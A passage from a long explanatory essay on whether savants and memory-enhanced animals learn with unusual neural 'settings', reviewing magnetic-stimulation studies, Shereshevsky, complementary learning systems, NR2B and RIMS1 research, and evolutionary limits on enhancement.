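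| Task | Healthy volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a dog, horse or face from memory in one minute | 11 | 4 drew in a markedly different style |
| Noticing a repeated word in a familiar proverb | The same 11 | 2 improved |
| Guessing how many items (50 to 150) appeared on a screen for 1.5 seconds | 12 | 10 improved just after the pulses, and 8 of those got worse again an hour later |
| Avoiding false memories | 14 | 36% fewer false memories |

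The drawing result is weak. A different style isn't necessarily a better one, and only two of the four people whose drawings changed had a session with sham (inactive) stimulation, during which their style did not change. These two were also the ones who improved at proofreading.

The guessing experiment is more persuasive. Each person made guesses before the pulses, just after them and an hour later. If the pulses did nothing, someone would have a one in three chance of doing best just after the real pulses and a two in three chance of not doing best just after the sham ones, so the chance of both is 2/9. The chance that at least eight of 12 people would show this pattern by luck is about one in 800, close to the one in a thousand that Snyder reports. This result is good evidence as long as the researchers chose the pattern before they saw the results. But participants may have been able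 to tell real pulses from sham ones, since people can feel real pulses on their scalp.

Oliver Sacks's story of the twins and the 111 matches partly inspired this experiment, but the volunteers only became better at estimating.

Snyder called the evidence preliminary in 2009 and said independent researchers needed to replicate it. He cited one other team that had reported better drawing. *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition* (Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues, 2024) also combined magnetic stimulation with drawing, but it targeted an area further back in the temporal lobe, so it was not a repeat of Snyder's study.

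Larger studies could confirm all these effects without supporting the settings explanation. Fifteen minutes of pulses leave almost no time to learn, so any improvement must come from using existing knowledge differently. Some savant skills also clearly depend on learning. DG went from 37% to 96% on dates in 1993, contrary to the view Snyder cites that practice doesn't improve savant skills. Suppressing part of the brain may reveal how a horse's leg bends to someone who has seen many horses, but someone who has never learned how calendars work couldn't produce the calendar for 2063 that way.

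### Has anyone measured a learning setting in a savant?

None of these studies measured the learning settings of savants' brains. The closest was the rat experiment, which directly measured how much connections strengthen, something like a learning rate, but the rats had no savant skill.

| Evidence | Who or what it comes from | Bearing on learning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that strengthen more | Rats exposed to valproic acid | Measures a setting, but not in savants |
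| Better perception of detail | Autistic people, mostly not savants | Measures perception; any difference in learning is an inference |
| Fast learning of tonal music | NP | Measures performance; expertise could explain it |
| New skills after brain damage | Patients | Suggests a change in the brain, possibly in access rather than learning |
| Changes after magnetic pulses | Healthy volunteers | Measures short-term performance, not learning |

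Brain scans don't settle whether savants' brains learn with different settings. Kim Peek's scans showed that he had no corpus callosum, but an image of the brain's structure cannot reveal how quickly its connections change.

Researchers could estimate a savant's learning rate from behaviour instead. They might show the person a long series of unfamiliar symbols in which certain symbols usually follow others, ask for a prediction each time, and change the pattern without warning. They could then estimate α, the learning rate in the earlier formula, from how far each surprise shifts the next prediction. A second test weeks later would help them estimate how quickly memories decay, because someone whose memories fade slowly would still know the old patterns.

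### Why are talents so narrow?

People are often good at one thing and bad at something closely related, a puzzle the AI researcher Beren Millidge described in 2025. Millidge can picture scenes in detail and quickly learns instruments and video games, but draws very badly and improves at it unusually slowly. Such unevenness makes the settings explanation harder to accept. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is mostly uniform and seems to run one general learning algorithm, so a change to the whole of it, such as more neurons or better insulation of nerve fibres, should make a person better or worse at everything.

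Artificial neural networks don't seem to have talents of this kind. They become good at whatever is in their training data, and two networks that start from different random connections don't obviously end up with different talents. But Millidge knew of no systematic study of this, so subtle talents could have gone unnoticed.

One possible answer is that settings vary from one part of the brain to another. *The Intense World Syndrome* proposes that the severity of the changes in each region depends on a person's genes and on the type and timing of the harm to the developing brain. But the changes in the rats were not very selective. The Markrams' team found overreactive circuits in the area for touch, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Millidge also doubts that regions are small enough to explain talents. There can hardly be a region for programming, which is only a couple of generations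 old, or one for calendars.

A regional difference could still produce a narrow talent if only a few skills depend on what that region does. Absolute pitch, for example, makes it much easier to reproduce a chord but doesn't help with finding the weekday of a date. Unusual settings in the parts of the brain that process sound could therefore favour music even if no region is dedicated to the piano. A similar component for calendar calculation is harder to think of, because that skill draws on memory and on handling sequences and numbers, abilities that have many other uses.

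Alternatively, a setting could affect the whole cortex but help with some tasks and hurt others. Byrnes writes in *The Intense World Theory of Autism* that one setting may be better for remembering details and another for generalising. A brain tuned for exact detail might do well with sonatas and badly with proverbs. It should also do well with other detailed, regular material. Snyder notes that many savants have several skills, and that savant skills mostly fall into five areas: art, music, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. But DG remembered dates and times better than other boys his age and numbers worse, which a setting that applied equally across his cortex would not explain.

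The third answer is that interest and practice magnify a small initial advantage. Suppose one child learns music 10% faster than other children but everything else at the normal rate. Because music goes well, the child spends 1,000 hours on it and none on drawing, while a typical child spends 500 hours on each. If each hour at the normal rate adds one unit of skill, the first child ends up with 1,100 units in music and none in drawing, and the typical child has 500 in each. If the first child had also divided the time equally, the lead in music would have been 50 units instead of 600.

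Some of the evidence fits this well. Mottron and colleagues report that perceptual differences in children who later receive an autism diagnosis appear at around nine months on average, before a child could have practised much. DG moved on to maps and weather when calendars stopped interesting him, and savants tutored by Hughes and colleagues were no better than other people at a skill they had not practised. Millidge accepts that practice widens the gaps but thinks initial learning speed matters more, because children who sit through the same lessons progress at very different rates. The two views are compatible, since the process needs some initial difference to magnify. The process can't account for skills that appear within days of an injury, but it could explain the skills of many savants who develop them in childhood.

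If it does, a savant's skill is weak evidence of how unusual their settings are. In the example, a 10% difference in learning rate leaves one child with more than twice the other's musical skill.

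## Does exceptional memory come at the cost of understanding?

Even if some savants do learn with unusual settings, that would be evidence of room for improvement only if the settings made them better learners overall. If a setting improves memory for detail by weakening generalisation, it only changes the balance between the two, and a machine built with it would remember more detail but understand less.

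Estimating a commuter's journey time shows how such a trade-off can arise. The journey takes 30 minutes on average but varies unpredictably from day to day, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A learner keeps a single estimate of the journey time and updates it daily with the rule from the first section, which closes a fixed fraction α of the gap between the estimate and the latest journey time. After many days, the estimate will differ from both the latest journey time and the next day's.

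| Learning rate (α) | Typical error about today's journey | Typical error about tomorrow's journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5.8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 1 | 0 minutes | 14.1 minutes |

The error for tomorrow is 10 × √(2/(2 − α)) minutes, and the error for today is (1 − α) times as large. Someone who knew the true average would still be off by about 10 minutes tomorrow, so the slow learner's forecast is almost as good as possible. The learner with α = 1 remembers today exactly but makes the worst forecast, because it treats today's traffic jam as normal.

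The trade-off exists because the learner uses a single number both to remember individual journeys and to estimate the average. A commuter who writes every journey in a diary can look up any day and also average the entries. After 100 days, that average would typically be within about a minute of the truth, while the slow learner's estimate would be out by 2.3 minutes. Whether exceptional memory impairs understanding therefore depends on whether the brain works more like the single number or the diary.

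### Solomon Shereshevsky

Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter, is the usual example of someone whose memory harmed his understanding. His editor noticed that he never took notes and sent him to be tested. He met Alexander Luria in 1926 (Mecacci, 2013, *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*) and took memory tests for over thirty years. Luria once read him the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, which he didn't speak. About 15 years later, according to History Today's *The Death of a Mnemonist*, Luria asked for it again without warning and Shereshevsky repeated it flawlessly. This is better evidence of exceptional memory than any of the stories about Kim Peek, because an investigator chose the material.

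Shereshevsky had strong synaesthesia, in which one kind of sensation sets off others. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes him remembering the way to a laboratory by a fence that tasted salty and had a piercing sound. Every word became a picture for him, and he saw the number 1 as a proud, well-built man. If he recalled a word wrongly, the accompanying sensations didn't match and he noticed the mistake. To remember a long list, he imagined the pictures placed along a street, then recalled them by walking past them in his mind, in either direction.

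The same pictures got in Shereshevsky's way when he read. When he read that someone was leaning against a tree, he saw a young man in a dark blue suit beside a linden, with woods all around. Then he read that the man was looking into a shop window, and he had to start the scene again. Poetry was worse, because each expression produced an image that clashed with the last. He could not grasp "infinity" because he could not see it, and he still saw something when he tried to picture "nothing". Gwern Branwen adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) that Shereshevsky remembered exactly how a face had looked but struggled to recognise it when it looked different.

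Luria also recorded strengths that retellings of the case tend to leave out. When Shereshevsky could picture all the facts of a problem, he solved it much better and faster than people with normal memories. He also spotted contradictions that writers had missed in their own stories, which is a kind of understanding that a memory for detail helps with.

It is hard to say how much of his memory came from technique. His mental street is a memory palace, which History Today calls his principal strategy. *The Man Who Remembered Everything and Thought It Was Normal*, a Literary Hub excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Charan Ranganath, credits his imagination above all. It says he apparently discovered the street method himself and used it to amplify his memory when he began performing for paying audiences. It also quotes the writer Reed Johnson, who researched him for years and concluded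 that more vivid images and stories gave him more durable memories.

Technique probably doesn't fully explain Shereshevsky's memory. He astonished his editor before he went on stage, and he told Luria that words often seemed to recall themselves. But many of the tests took place after he had become a professional mnemonist, and nobody compared him with an ordinary person who had practised the method for as long. Even basic facts about his life are uncertain. Mecacci gives his birth as Torzhok in 1896, while History Today gives Rezhitsa in the 1880s. Luria's full file on him survives, and Mecacci hopes someone will study it.

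The case is also weak evidence for a trade-off, because the man's trouble with abstract ideas came from his mental images. Someone with equally vivid and uncontrollable images but a poor memory might be just as baffled by the word "nothing". A review of Luria's book in The New York Review of Books similarly points out that the man was unusual for his extraordinarily concrete thinking as well as his memory. It also notes that classical and medieval scholars deliberately cultivated memory systems like his, and that educated people before printing handled abstractions easily.

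Luria's method made it easy to find a connection between the gift and the weaknesses, because he chose people with one dominant trait and tried to deduce the rest of their personality from it. He called this "romantic science" and conceded that its practitioners sometimes let artistic preferences and intuitions take over.

### A fast store and a slow one

Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain has something like both the slow learner's number and the diary. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updates the theory. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, learns general knowledge by making small changes to connections that many memories share. It has to learn slowly, partly because small steps average out the noise in single experiences, as in the commuter example. Another reason is that the best strength for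 each connection depends on all the others, so early in learning there is little reliable guidance about how to change any of them.

A person with only this system would need several encounters with a lion at a watering hole before learning to avoid it. Storing the first encounter at once would require large changes that could damage what the person already knew about other animals, a problem called catastrophic interference. In the theory, the hippocampus solves this by giving each experience its own pattern of active neurons, even when two experiences are similar, so a new memory barely disturbs the old ones. A fragment of a memory, such as the sight of the watering hole, can bring back the rest. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays its memories, and the neocortex gradually learns from the mixture.

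People with damage to both hippocampi have great difficulty remembering anything new but keep their language, reading and general knowledge, as the theory predicts. But the division isn't strict. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the hippocampus can support some generalisation by reactivating several related memories together. The neocortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows, which may partly explain why experts like NP pick up new material in their own field so fast.

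In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023), Sun, Advani and colleagues asked how much the hippocampus should pass on to the neocortex. In their model, a "teacher" network represents the environment and turns 100 input values into an output with random noise added. A "notebook" network, representing the hippocampus, stores 100 examples immediately. It then replays them to a "student" network, representing the neocortex, which slowly learns to predict the teacher's output.

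With no noise, every replay improved both the student's memory of the examples and its predictions for new cases. With moderate noise, its predictions improved for a while and then got worse, because it had started to treat chance patterns in those 100 examples as rules, which is called overfitting. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay made its predictions worse.

Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops transferring a memory from the hippocampus to the neocortex when more transfer would make its predictions worse. They imagine a girl spending a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that strawberries taste sweet, but the fact that his shirt matched the strawberries should stay in the hippocampus, where she can still recall it. Arbitrary facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can also be worth transferring if they are reliable.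 Nobody knows how the brain would judge reliability, and Sun and colleagues say the assumptions they need to fit past experiments may be wrong.

In this model, exceptional memory need not reduce understanding. The notebook recalled its examples accurately from the start, and enlarging it improved recall without worsening the student's predictions. A brain that never stopped transferring examples from the notebook to the student would overfit and gain little, since the notebook already held the details. People with HSAM, whose intelligence is generally ordinary, look more like people with a larger notebook for personal events.

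### Is forgetting useful?

*The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) argues that a good memory system has to forget. Forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information and prevents overfitting to particular events. In the paper's view, the purpose of memory is to make good decisions, and a perfect record may be unhelpful for that.

Richards and Frankland also review evidence that brains forget actively. In one experiment, normal mice recognised a familiar object a day after seeing it but not after three days. When researchers blocked a protein called Rac1 in the hippocampus, mice still recognised the object after five days. When researchers made Rac1 overactive, mice forgot it within a day. So biology regulates how fast memories decay, and researchers can change the rate in either direction. But remembering an object for longer doesn't show that a mouse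 has become worse at generalising. Richards and Frankland cite Shereshevsky as a human example of the harm of remembering too much.

Forgetting is only one way to generalise. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* describes another, in which the brain picks out a feature that recurs across many situations and strengthens its knowledge of that feature. This process does not require the brain to forget the details.

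Understanding may cause poor memory, rather than the other way round. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that a learner who has worked out the rule behind a task makes fewer errors. Since errors drive lasting changes in the connections, that learner generalises better but retains less. Studies of people learning from rewards have found a similar pattern. If this is common, ordinary people may forget details because they have already understood the situation, and preventing this forgetting would not reduce their understanding.

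### Neural network models of autism

In two older models, changing one setting improves memory for detail but worsens generalisation. Cohen (1994), in *An Artificial Neural-Network Analog of Learning in Autism*, varied the number of connections in a simulated network, because studies of brain tissue had suggested that autistic people have too few in some regions or too many in others. With too few connections, the network did poorly on both its training examples and new ones. With too many, it learned the training examples very well but did worse on new ones, because it relied on details peculiar to the training examples.

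McClelland (2000), in *The Basis of Hyperspecificity in Autism*, tried to explain why autistic children often apply what they have learned only in the situation where they learned it. He suggested that their brains may encode similar concepts in sets of neurons that overlap unusually little. Suppose a poodle and a spaniel each activate 100 neurons. If 80 are the same, most of what a child learns about the poodle will carry over to the spaniel. If only five are the same, hardly any will, but the child will rarely confuse the two dogs. In terms of complementary learning systems, the neocortex would be storing concepts somewhat as the hippocampus stores events. McClelland called the idea highly preliminary.

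In these models, a single change can produce both a strength and a weakness, but that doesn't establish that the same thing happened in savants. Savants also generalise better than the models suggest, as NP did with unfamiliar tonal music and DG with unfamiliar years. An overfitted network does badly on new cases of the kind it was trained on, whereas these savants do well on new cases in their own field and badly at unrelated things. The rats exposed to valproic acid don't fit the models either, since they had extra local connections but generalised their fears more than other rats.

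### Savants as human language models

Branwen goes much further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a proposal he labels speculative. Language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, can memorise whole pages after seeing them once in training, which almost no person can do. Yet they need vastly more words than a child hears, and they make baffling mistakes. Branwen suggests that extensive memorisation hinders abstraction. In his account, a network that can fit its data by memorising never finds the underlying rule, while typical human brains are tuned to forget the details and keep looking for the rule.

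His main illustration is "grokking". Researchers train a small network on simple arithmetic, and it soon gets every training problem right but nearly every new one wrong. If they keep training it long enough, it sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general method and begins to solve the new problems too. Weight decay, the setting that helped networks learn the calendar, makes this more likely because it keeps connection strengths small, and memorising is easier with large ones.

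Branwen thinks the brain gets the same result by having an enormous number of connections and changing them in large steps, which amounts to a high learning rate. A memorised solution depends on precisely set connections, which large steps keep disrupting. In the commuter example, by contrast, a high learning rate fixed the latest event in memory. The same learning rate can have opposite effects in different learners, so an unusual memory alone doesn't show whether someone's rate is high or low.

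Branwen thinks savants can result when damage weakens the brain's higher-level processes and exposes simpler learning underneath. As evidence, he cites Peek's early memorising and trouble with proverbs, and the left-hemisphere damage common among savants. The physician John Langdon Down described an illiterate child who would pick up a book and improvise stories from it. Branwen compares this to language models inventing facts. Among about 100 well-described savants, the highest IQ was 114.

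The IQ figure is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems, because the definition of a savant usually excludes exceptionally intelligent people with the same skill. This is why the literature treats YV and John Conway as experts rather than savants. Excluding such people would make a skill seem linked to low intelligence even if the two were unrelated. The malformations in Peek's brain could also have impaired his understanding of proverbs regardless of his memory.

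The mathematician John von Neumann is a more direct problem for the theory, since he could reportedly recite whole books. Branwen asks whether so much knowledge and calculating power held back his originality, and von Neumann himself reportedly said that people would remember Kurt Gödel and forget him. But someone who compares badly only with Gödel is hardly an example of poor understanding, and nobody can know whether a worse memory would have made him more original.

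Branwen also points out that memorising helps people understand. In research on spaced repetition, in which people review material at increasing intervals, better memory seems to improve understanding even of abstract subjects. A student who keeps forgetting what A and B are will struggle to see that A + B = C. Grokking itself begins with memorising the examples. Branwen answers that a few well-chosen examples help understanding but masses of trivia hinder it. That is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that memory and abstraction are opposed.

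Branwen's examples of poor abstraction also come from language models of around 2024, such as GPT-4's unreliable arithmetic. Newer models reason far better and still know more facts than any person. To test the theory, Branwen suggests training small networks on arithmetic with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and checking whether they improve faster on the hardest problems. The full version of the test would train a network with 10 to 100 trillion adjustable connections on only about 100 million words.

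### Could an artificial learner have both?

An artificial learner can store individual examples as well as train a slowly changing network, and the stored examples can help the network understand. In Sun and colleagues' model, a network (the "student") that replayed examples from a memory store (the "notebook") generalised better than a student that saw each example only once. The advantage was largest when the student had about as many examples as adjustable connections, and small when data were abundant. Unlimited replay also caused the worst overfitting when examples and connections were about equal in number, so replay has to be limited. One simple method is to hold back 10% to 20% of the stored examples, test the student on them, and stop replaying when its errors start to rise.

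Kumaran and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have already built networks with separate memory modules resembling the hippocampus. So a brain-like learning algorithm could probably far exceed typical human recall without losing the ability to generalise. The room for improvement here is mostly in memory. A complete record gives the learner more to learn from, but finding the right pattern still depends on the slower system.

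Retrieval could still be a problem. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* reports a benefit from forgetting even in an artificial agent that chooses its actions by consulting stored episodes. An engineer could keep the full record and let the agent consult only part of it. Shereshevsky had much less control over what he recalled. He imagined wiping the blackboard on which he pictured his numbers, and he wrote down things he wanted to forget and burned the paper, but he still remembered. Then one evening, exhausted after three performances, he found that an old chart of numbers wouldn't appear if he didn't want to see it.

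## Can changing one biological setting improve learning?

A savant's brain may differ from other people's in hundreds of ways, so it is very hard to tell which difference produced the skill. Experiments on mice largely avoid this problem because researchers can alter one gene and compare the altered mice with littermates that lack the change. If the altered mice consistently learn better, the gene is very probably the reason.

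### The NMDA receptor

Much of this research concerns the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane of a neuron that receives signals. The channel lets calcium in only when the sending neuron releases a chemical called glutamate, which binds to the receptor, while the receiving neuron is already active. Otherwise, a magnesium ion blocks the channel. The calcium then switches on enzymes that strengthen the connection between the two neurons. If a mouse hears a tone just as it gets a shock, these receptors help it learn to associate the tone with the shock.

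Neuroscientists call this lasting increase in strength long-term potentiation. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes experiments from the 1980s in which Richard Morris and his colleagues showed that blocking the receptors with a drug impaired both potentiation and spatial learning. Later, researchers deleted an essential part of the receptor from one region of the hippocampus in mice. These mice had poor spatial memory but could still learn other things.

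These experiments show that learning needs the receptor, but not that a more active receptor would improve learning. The receptor's normal activity may already be as much as learning can use.

In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues tested whether more receptor activity would improve learning. They gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, one of the receptor's components. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, so they can link events slightly further apart in time. Young animals have a lot of NR2B, but another component, NR2A, becomes more common as they mature. In this respect, the altered mice kept a youthful setting into adulthood.

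The mice did better on several kinds of test. In one, they explored two objects for five minutes, and later the researchers replaced one of them. A mouse that remembers the familiar object spends more time on the new one. The altered mice remembered better than other mice after one day and after three, but not after a week. They also had stronger memories of a place or tone that had come with a shock, and they learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool more quickly. Wright, Rodriguez-Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy*, note that in later work the altered mice still outperformed other mice of the same age when they were old.

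The altered mice also lost their fear faster when the tone or place stopped predicting a shock. A higher learning rate would have this effect, whereas whatever made fears persistent in the rats exposed to valproic acid would not.

In 2001, another group found that the altered mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation, although their reactions to brief pain were normal. The forebrain uses NMDA receptors both to process pain and to form memories, so a change that strengthens memory can also increase pain.

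### Does the effect hold up?

Later studies extended the result to another species and another kind of memory. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reported a similar improvement in rats. *Genetic Overexpression of NR2B Subunit Enhances Social Recognition Memory* (Jacobs and Tsien, 2012) reported that mice with extra NR2B were better at remembering animals they had met, including animals of other strains and species. Joe Tsien led the 1999 research and worked on both later studies, so they are not fully independent replications.

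*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* reports a test of working memory, which holds information for a short time while an animal uses it. Mice with extra NR2B and normal mice visited one arm of a T-shaped maze and then had to choose the other arm. Both groups did about equally well in training. With a one-minute delay between visits, the mice with extra NR2B chose correctly 75% of the time and the normal mice 55%. With a three-minute delay, the scores were 64% and 50%. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so the normal mice had apparently forgotten which arm they had visited by then.

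Extra NR2B made no detectable difference during training but a large difference after a delay, which looks more like slower forgetting than faster learning. Fast extinction of fear, however, looks more like a high learning rate. One gene may be changing both settings, or learning rate and forgetting rate may not be as separate in the brain as they are in engineering.

More potentiation doesn't always improve memory. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* (2014) compares mice with several altered versions of the receptor. Some versions combined the body of one component with the tail of another, the part inside the neuron that passes signals on. NR2A with the tail of NR2B increased potentiation and improved memory, as extra NR2B does. NR2B with the tail of NR2A also increased potentiation, but it interfered with the weakening of connections, and these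 mice had worse memory.

The tail therefore seems to matter a great deal, so the longer opening time can't fully explain the 1999 result. The study also suggests why weakening is important. If a mouse hears a tone and smells food just before a shock, connections for both may grow stronger. When the smell later appears without a shock, its connection should weaken, or the mouse will keep associations that were only coincidences. Mice with extra NR2A also had trouble weakening connections, and their long-term memory was poor. The rats exposed to valproic acid had too much of both NR2A and NR2B, which may partly explain why they didn't become better learners in general.

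### Other changes that help mice learn

Altering a gene that is active in the brain usually makes a mouse's memory worse, if it has any effect. But by 2009, when Yong-Seok Lee and Alcino Silva reviewed the field, researchers had found around 30 changes that improved memory. *Screening and personalizing nootropic drugs and cognitive modulator regimens in silico* cites their review to show how varied these changes are. Some make neurons easier to excite, for example, and others reduce the signals that inhibit neurons.

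Several of the changes that improve learning act on the chain of events that begins when calcium enters a neuron. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* (2024) describes mice with extra CaMKIV, an enzyme that helps switch on genes needed for lasting memories. These mice remembered better both as young adults and in old age. Partly blocking calcineurin, an enzyme that opposes the strengthening of synapses, improved memory for objects and places. If evolution had pushed every part of this system to its limit, so many different changes would be unlikely to help.

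However, some of the same animals did worse on other tests or had other abnormalities.

| Genetic change in mice | Improvement | Cost or abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Extra NR2B | Memory for objects, places, fear and other animals; working memory | Stronger reaction to lasting pain |
| Loss of Dlg3 | Faster learning to choose between two options; better selective attention | Impaired spatial learning |
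| Loss of Tsc1 in one type of cell in the cerebellum | Faster learning of a decision task | Fewer of these cells; autism-like features |

Dlg3 normally helps organise the receiving side of a connection between neurons. *Psychopathology and cognitive performance in individuals with membrane-associated guanylate kinase mutations* discusses the mixed results in mice that lack it. Faults in the same gene cause intellectual disability in people, so a gain on one laboratory task can come from a change that is harmful overall.

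The result for Tsc1 is closer to what the settings explanation predicts for savants. In *Cerebellar acceleration of learning in an evidence-accumulation task* (2026), mice had to learn to weigh up evidence before making a choice. Eight altered mice completed the training in a median of 3,211 trials, 37% fewer than the median of 5,106 for 23 normal littermates. The advantage was about the same early and late in training. So animals with autism-like features learned an unfamiliar skill faster than others, unlike the savants tutored by Hughes and colleagues. With only eight altered mice, though, the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

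These results are hard to apply to human intelligence, partly because the tests are so simple. Most measure only whether a mouse remembers one thing for minutes or days. A laboratory mouse also lives in a small cage with little to do, so its memory may have room to improve that a wild mouse's doesn't. And journals are more likely to publish a study that finds unexpectedly clever mice than one that finds ordinary mice.

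### The family with a RIMS1 mutation

The best-known human case comes from a British family whose members tended to lose their sight gradually from their twenties or thirties. Affected members carried a mutation in RIMS1, a gene for a protein that helps neurons release their chemical signals. Mice without the protein have great difficulty learning. But Sisodiya, Thompson and colleagues reported in *Genetic enhancement of cognition in a kindred with cone–rod dystrophy* (2007) that the affected relatives had unusually good cognitive abilities.

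Wright and colleagues report that eight affected and seven unaffected relatives took the tests. The affected people had above-average verbal IQs, but their scores for memory and executive function (planning and self-control) varied, with some below average.

The most careful comparison was between five affected people and four of their unaffected siblings, who had much the same upbringing. The affected group did better on eight of 11 measures, including vocabulary, repeating digits and learning lists of words. Their advantage on story recall was not statistically significant. Overall, a difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. The affected group was about 13 years older on average, which would, if anything, have lowered their scores.

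Sisodiya and colleagues looked for similar effects in a larger group of people. They found no association between common variants of RIMS1 and verbal IQ. They also sequenced the gene in the group's 24 top scorers and found no other mutation that could explain high ability. They concluded that the original mutation might enhance cognition, but that nobody should accept this without more evidence.

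A 2022 study in fruit flies found a possible mechanism. A neuron stores its chemical signals in tiny packets, and calcium triggers their release. In flies with the equivalent mutation, neurons had more release sites, more packets ready for release, and a closer link between calcium and release. The mutation therefore made the flies' connections more effective, and the researchers suggested that it might do the same in the family. However, a stronger signal doesn't necessarily improve learning.

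Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022) weakened the case in the same year with *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*. They found that a mutation in a different gene, PROM1, explained the family's loss of sight. All nine affected relatives they could test had the PROM1 mutation, while one person with the eye disease did not have the RIMS1 mutation. The researchers also found 27 other patients with the same PROM1 mutation and very similar eye disease.

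The 2007 comparison can't separate the effects of the RIMS1 and PROM1 mutations, because the siblings who had one generally had the other. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues think RIMS1 may still be responsible for the cognitive difference, but PROM1 is also involved in making new neurons in the hippocampus. Wright and colleagues mention two other families with the PROM1 mutation. In one, three of the four affected people tested had average to superior verbal recall. In the other, one person had average verbal learning and one did worse, so the PROM1 mutation doesn't reliably improve memory.

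Losing sight might itself improve verbal skills, since a person who can't read notes has to remember what people say. Wright and colleagues compared 21 people who had eye disease caused by the CRB1 gene with 42 people who had other inherited eye conditions. The CRB1 group was better at learning lists, but both groups had higher verbal IQs than the general population. Education could also explain this, because the study didn't control for it. But most of these people had lost their sight in childhood, so they had much longer to adapt than the family with the RIMS1 mutation.

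RIMS1 could now be tested much better using UK Biobank, a medical study of half a million people. The mutation is surprisingly common, with up to about one carrier per 3,800 Europeans, so the study should include up to about 130 carriers, almost all without the PROM1 mutation. If they all took an IQ test, their average score would be accurate to within about three points. An effect as large as the one suspected in the family should be easy to see.

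### Why hasn't evolution already done this?

If one extra gene improves memory, it is odd that mice don't already have it. Duplicated genes are common, and they have had millions of years to arise and spread. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turn this puzzle into a general test for proposed enhancements. They observe that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire, so anyone who expects a particular change to work should explain why it hasn't already evolved.

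The online entry *evolution heuristic* summarises the three kinds of explanation their argument allows. One is that conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. When food was scarce, a slightly better memory might not have been worth an extra meal a day, but for most people in rich countries it would be now.

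Alternatively, evolution may favour different traits from the ones people want. A change that makes someone a better mathematician may be harmless and still not spread, because it doesn't lead to more descendants.

Evolution may also be unable to make the change. It can only modify what already exists, and each step generally has to avoid doing much harm. For example, the retina's nerve fibres run in front of its light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a blind spot. An engineer could redesign the eye to avoid this, but evolution would have to go through partly rewired eyes that might be useless.

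A restriction on evolution is unlikely to explain why mice don't already have extra NR2B, since the change only requires more of a protein they already make. More probably, extra NR2B has drawbacks outside the laboratory, such as more pain, or a better memory for objects helps wild mice very little. The experiment shows that memory can improve, but either of these explanations would give less reason to think the whole animal is better off. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) again warned that enhancements often backfire.

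### Do enhancements always have a cost?

Some psychologists argue that enhancing the mind usually has drawbacks, partly because many mental traits work best at a middle level. Suppose someone picking berries can strip 45% of a bush in one minute, 83% in three and nearly all of it in ten, and the next bush is five minutes' walk away. Leaving each bush after one minute yields about 4.5 bushes' worth of berries an hour, compared with about 6 after three minutes and 4 after ten. A drug that makes people stay focused for longer would help a picker who leaves too soon, but it would reduce the harvest of one who already leaves at the right time.

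Some studies have found that stimulants help only people who start at a lower level. In one, the alertness drug modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were initially poor at a word-association task but impaired those who were initially good at it. Both drugs can therefore be useful without raising the highest level that people reach.

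Another reason is that abilities share limited resources. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of something, such as energy, between two abilities, and the performance of each is the square root of its share. An equal split gives each a score of 7.1. Moving 20 units from one to the other raises the second score by 1.3 but lowers the first by 1.6. If evolution has already produced the best split for survival and reproduction, any change to it will do more harm than good by that measure.

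The argument is sound if evolution has found the best split and the total can't grow. But a brain with 140 units could give 70 to each ability, and both scores would rise by 1.3. A larger brain is difficult for humans because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would make walking less efficient. These limits on brain size are unrelated to how learning works.

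### Is the brain already close to its limits?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell takes a stronger position in the 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be, given its size, its power supply of about ten watts, and the amount of experience a person gets. On this view, evolution has already found most of the improvements an engineer might hope to make.

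Cannell argues that it is misleading to judge the brain's efficiency against the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. By that standard, the brain looks extremely wasteful. If it has 10¹⁴ connections that each pass one signal per second, and it runs on ten watts, each signal uses 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 30 million times the minimum. But a signal does more work than erasing one bit, and it has to be reliable and travel along a fibre. These requirements raise the practical minimum enormously.

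Critics pointed out that existing cables can carry signals over long distances with much less energy than Cannell's estimate implied. The energy needed for a reliable calculation also depends on how it is done, so nobody can be sure that the brain's way uses the least energy.

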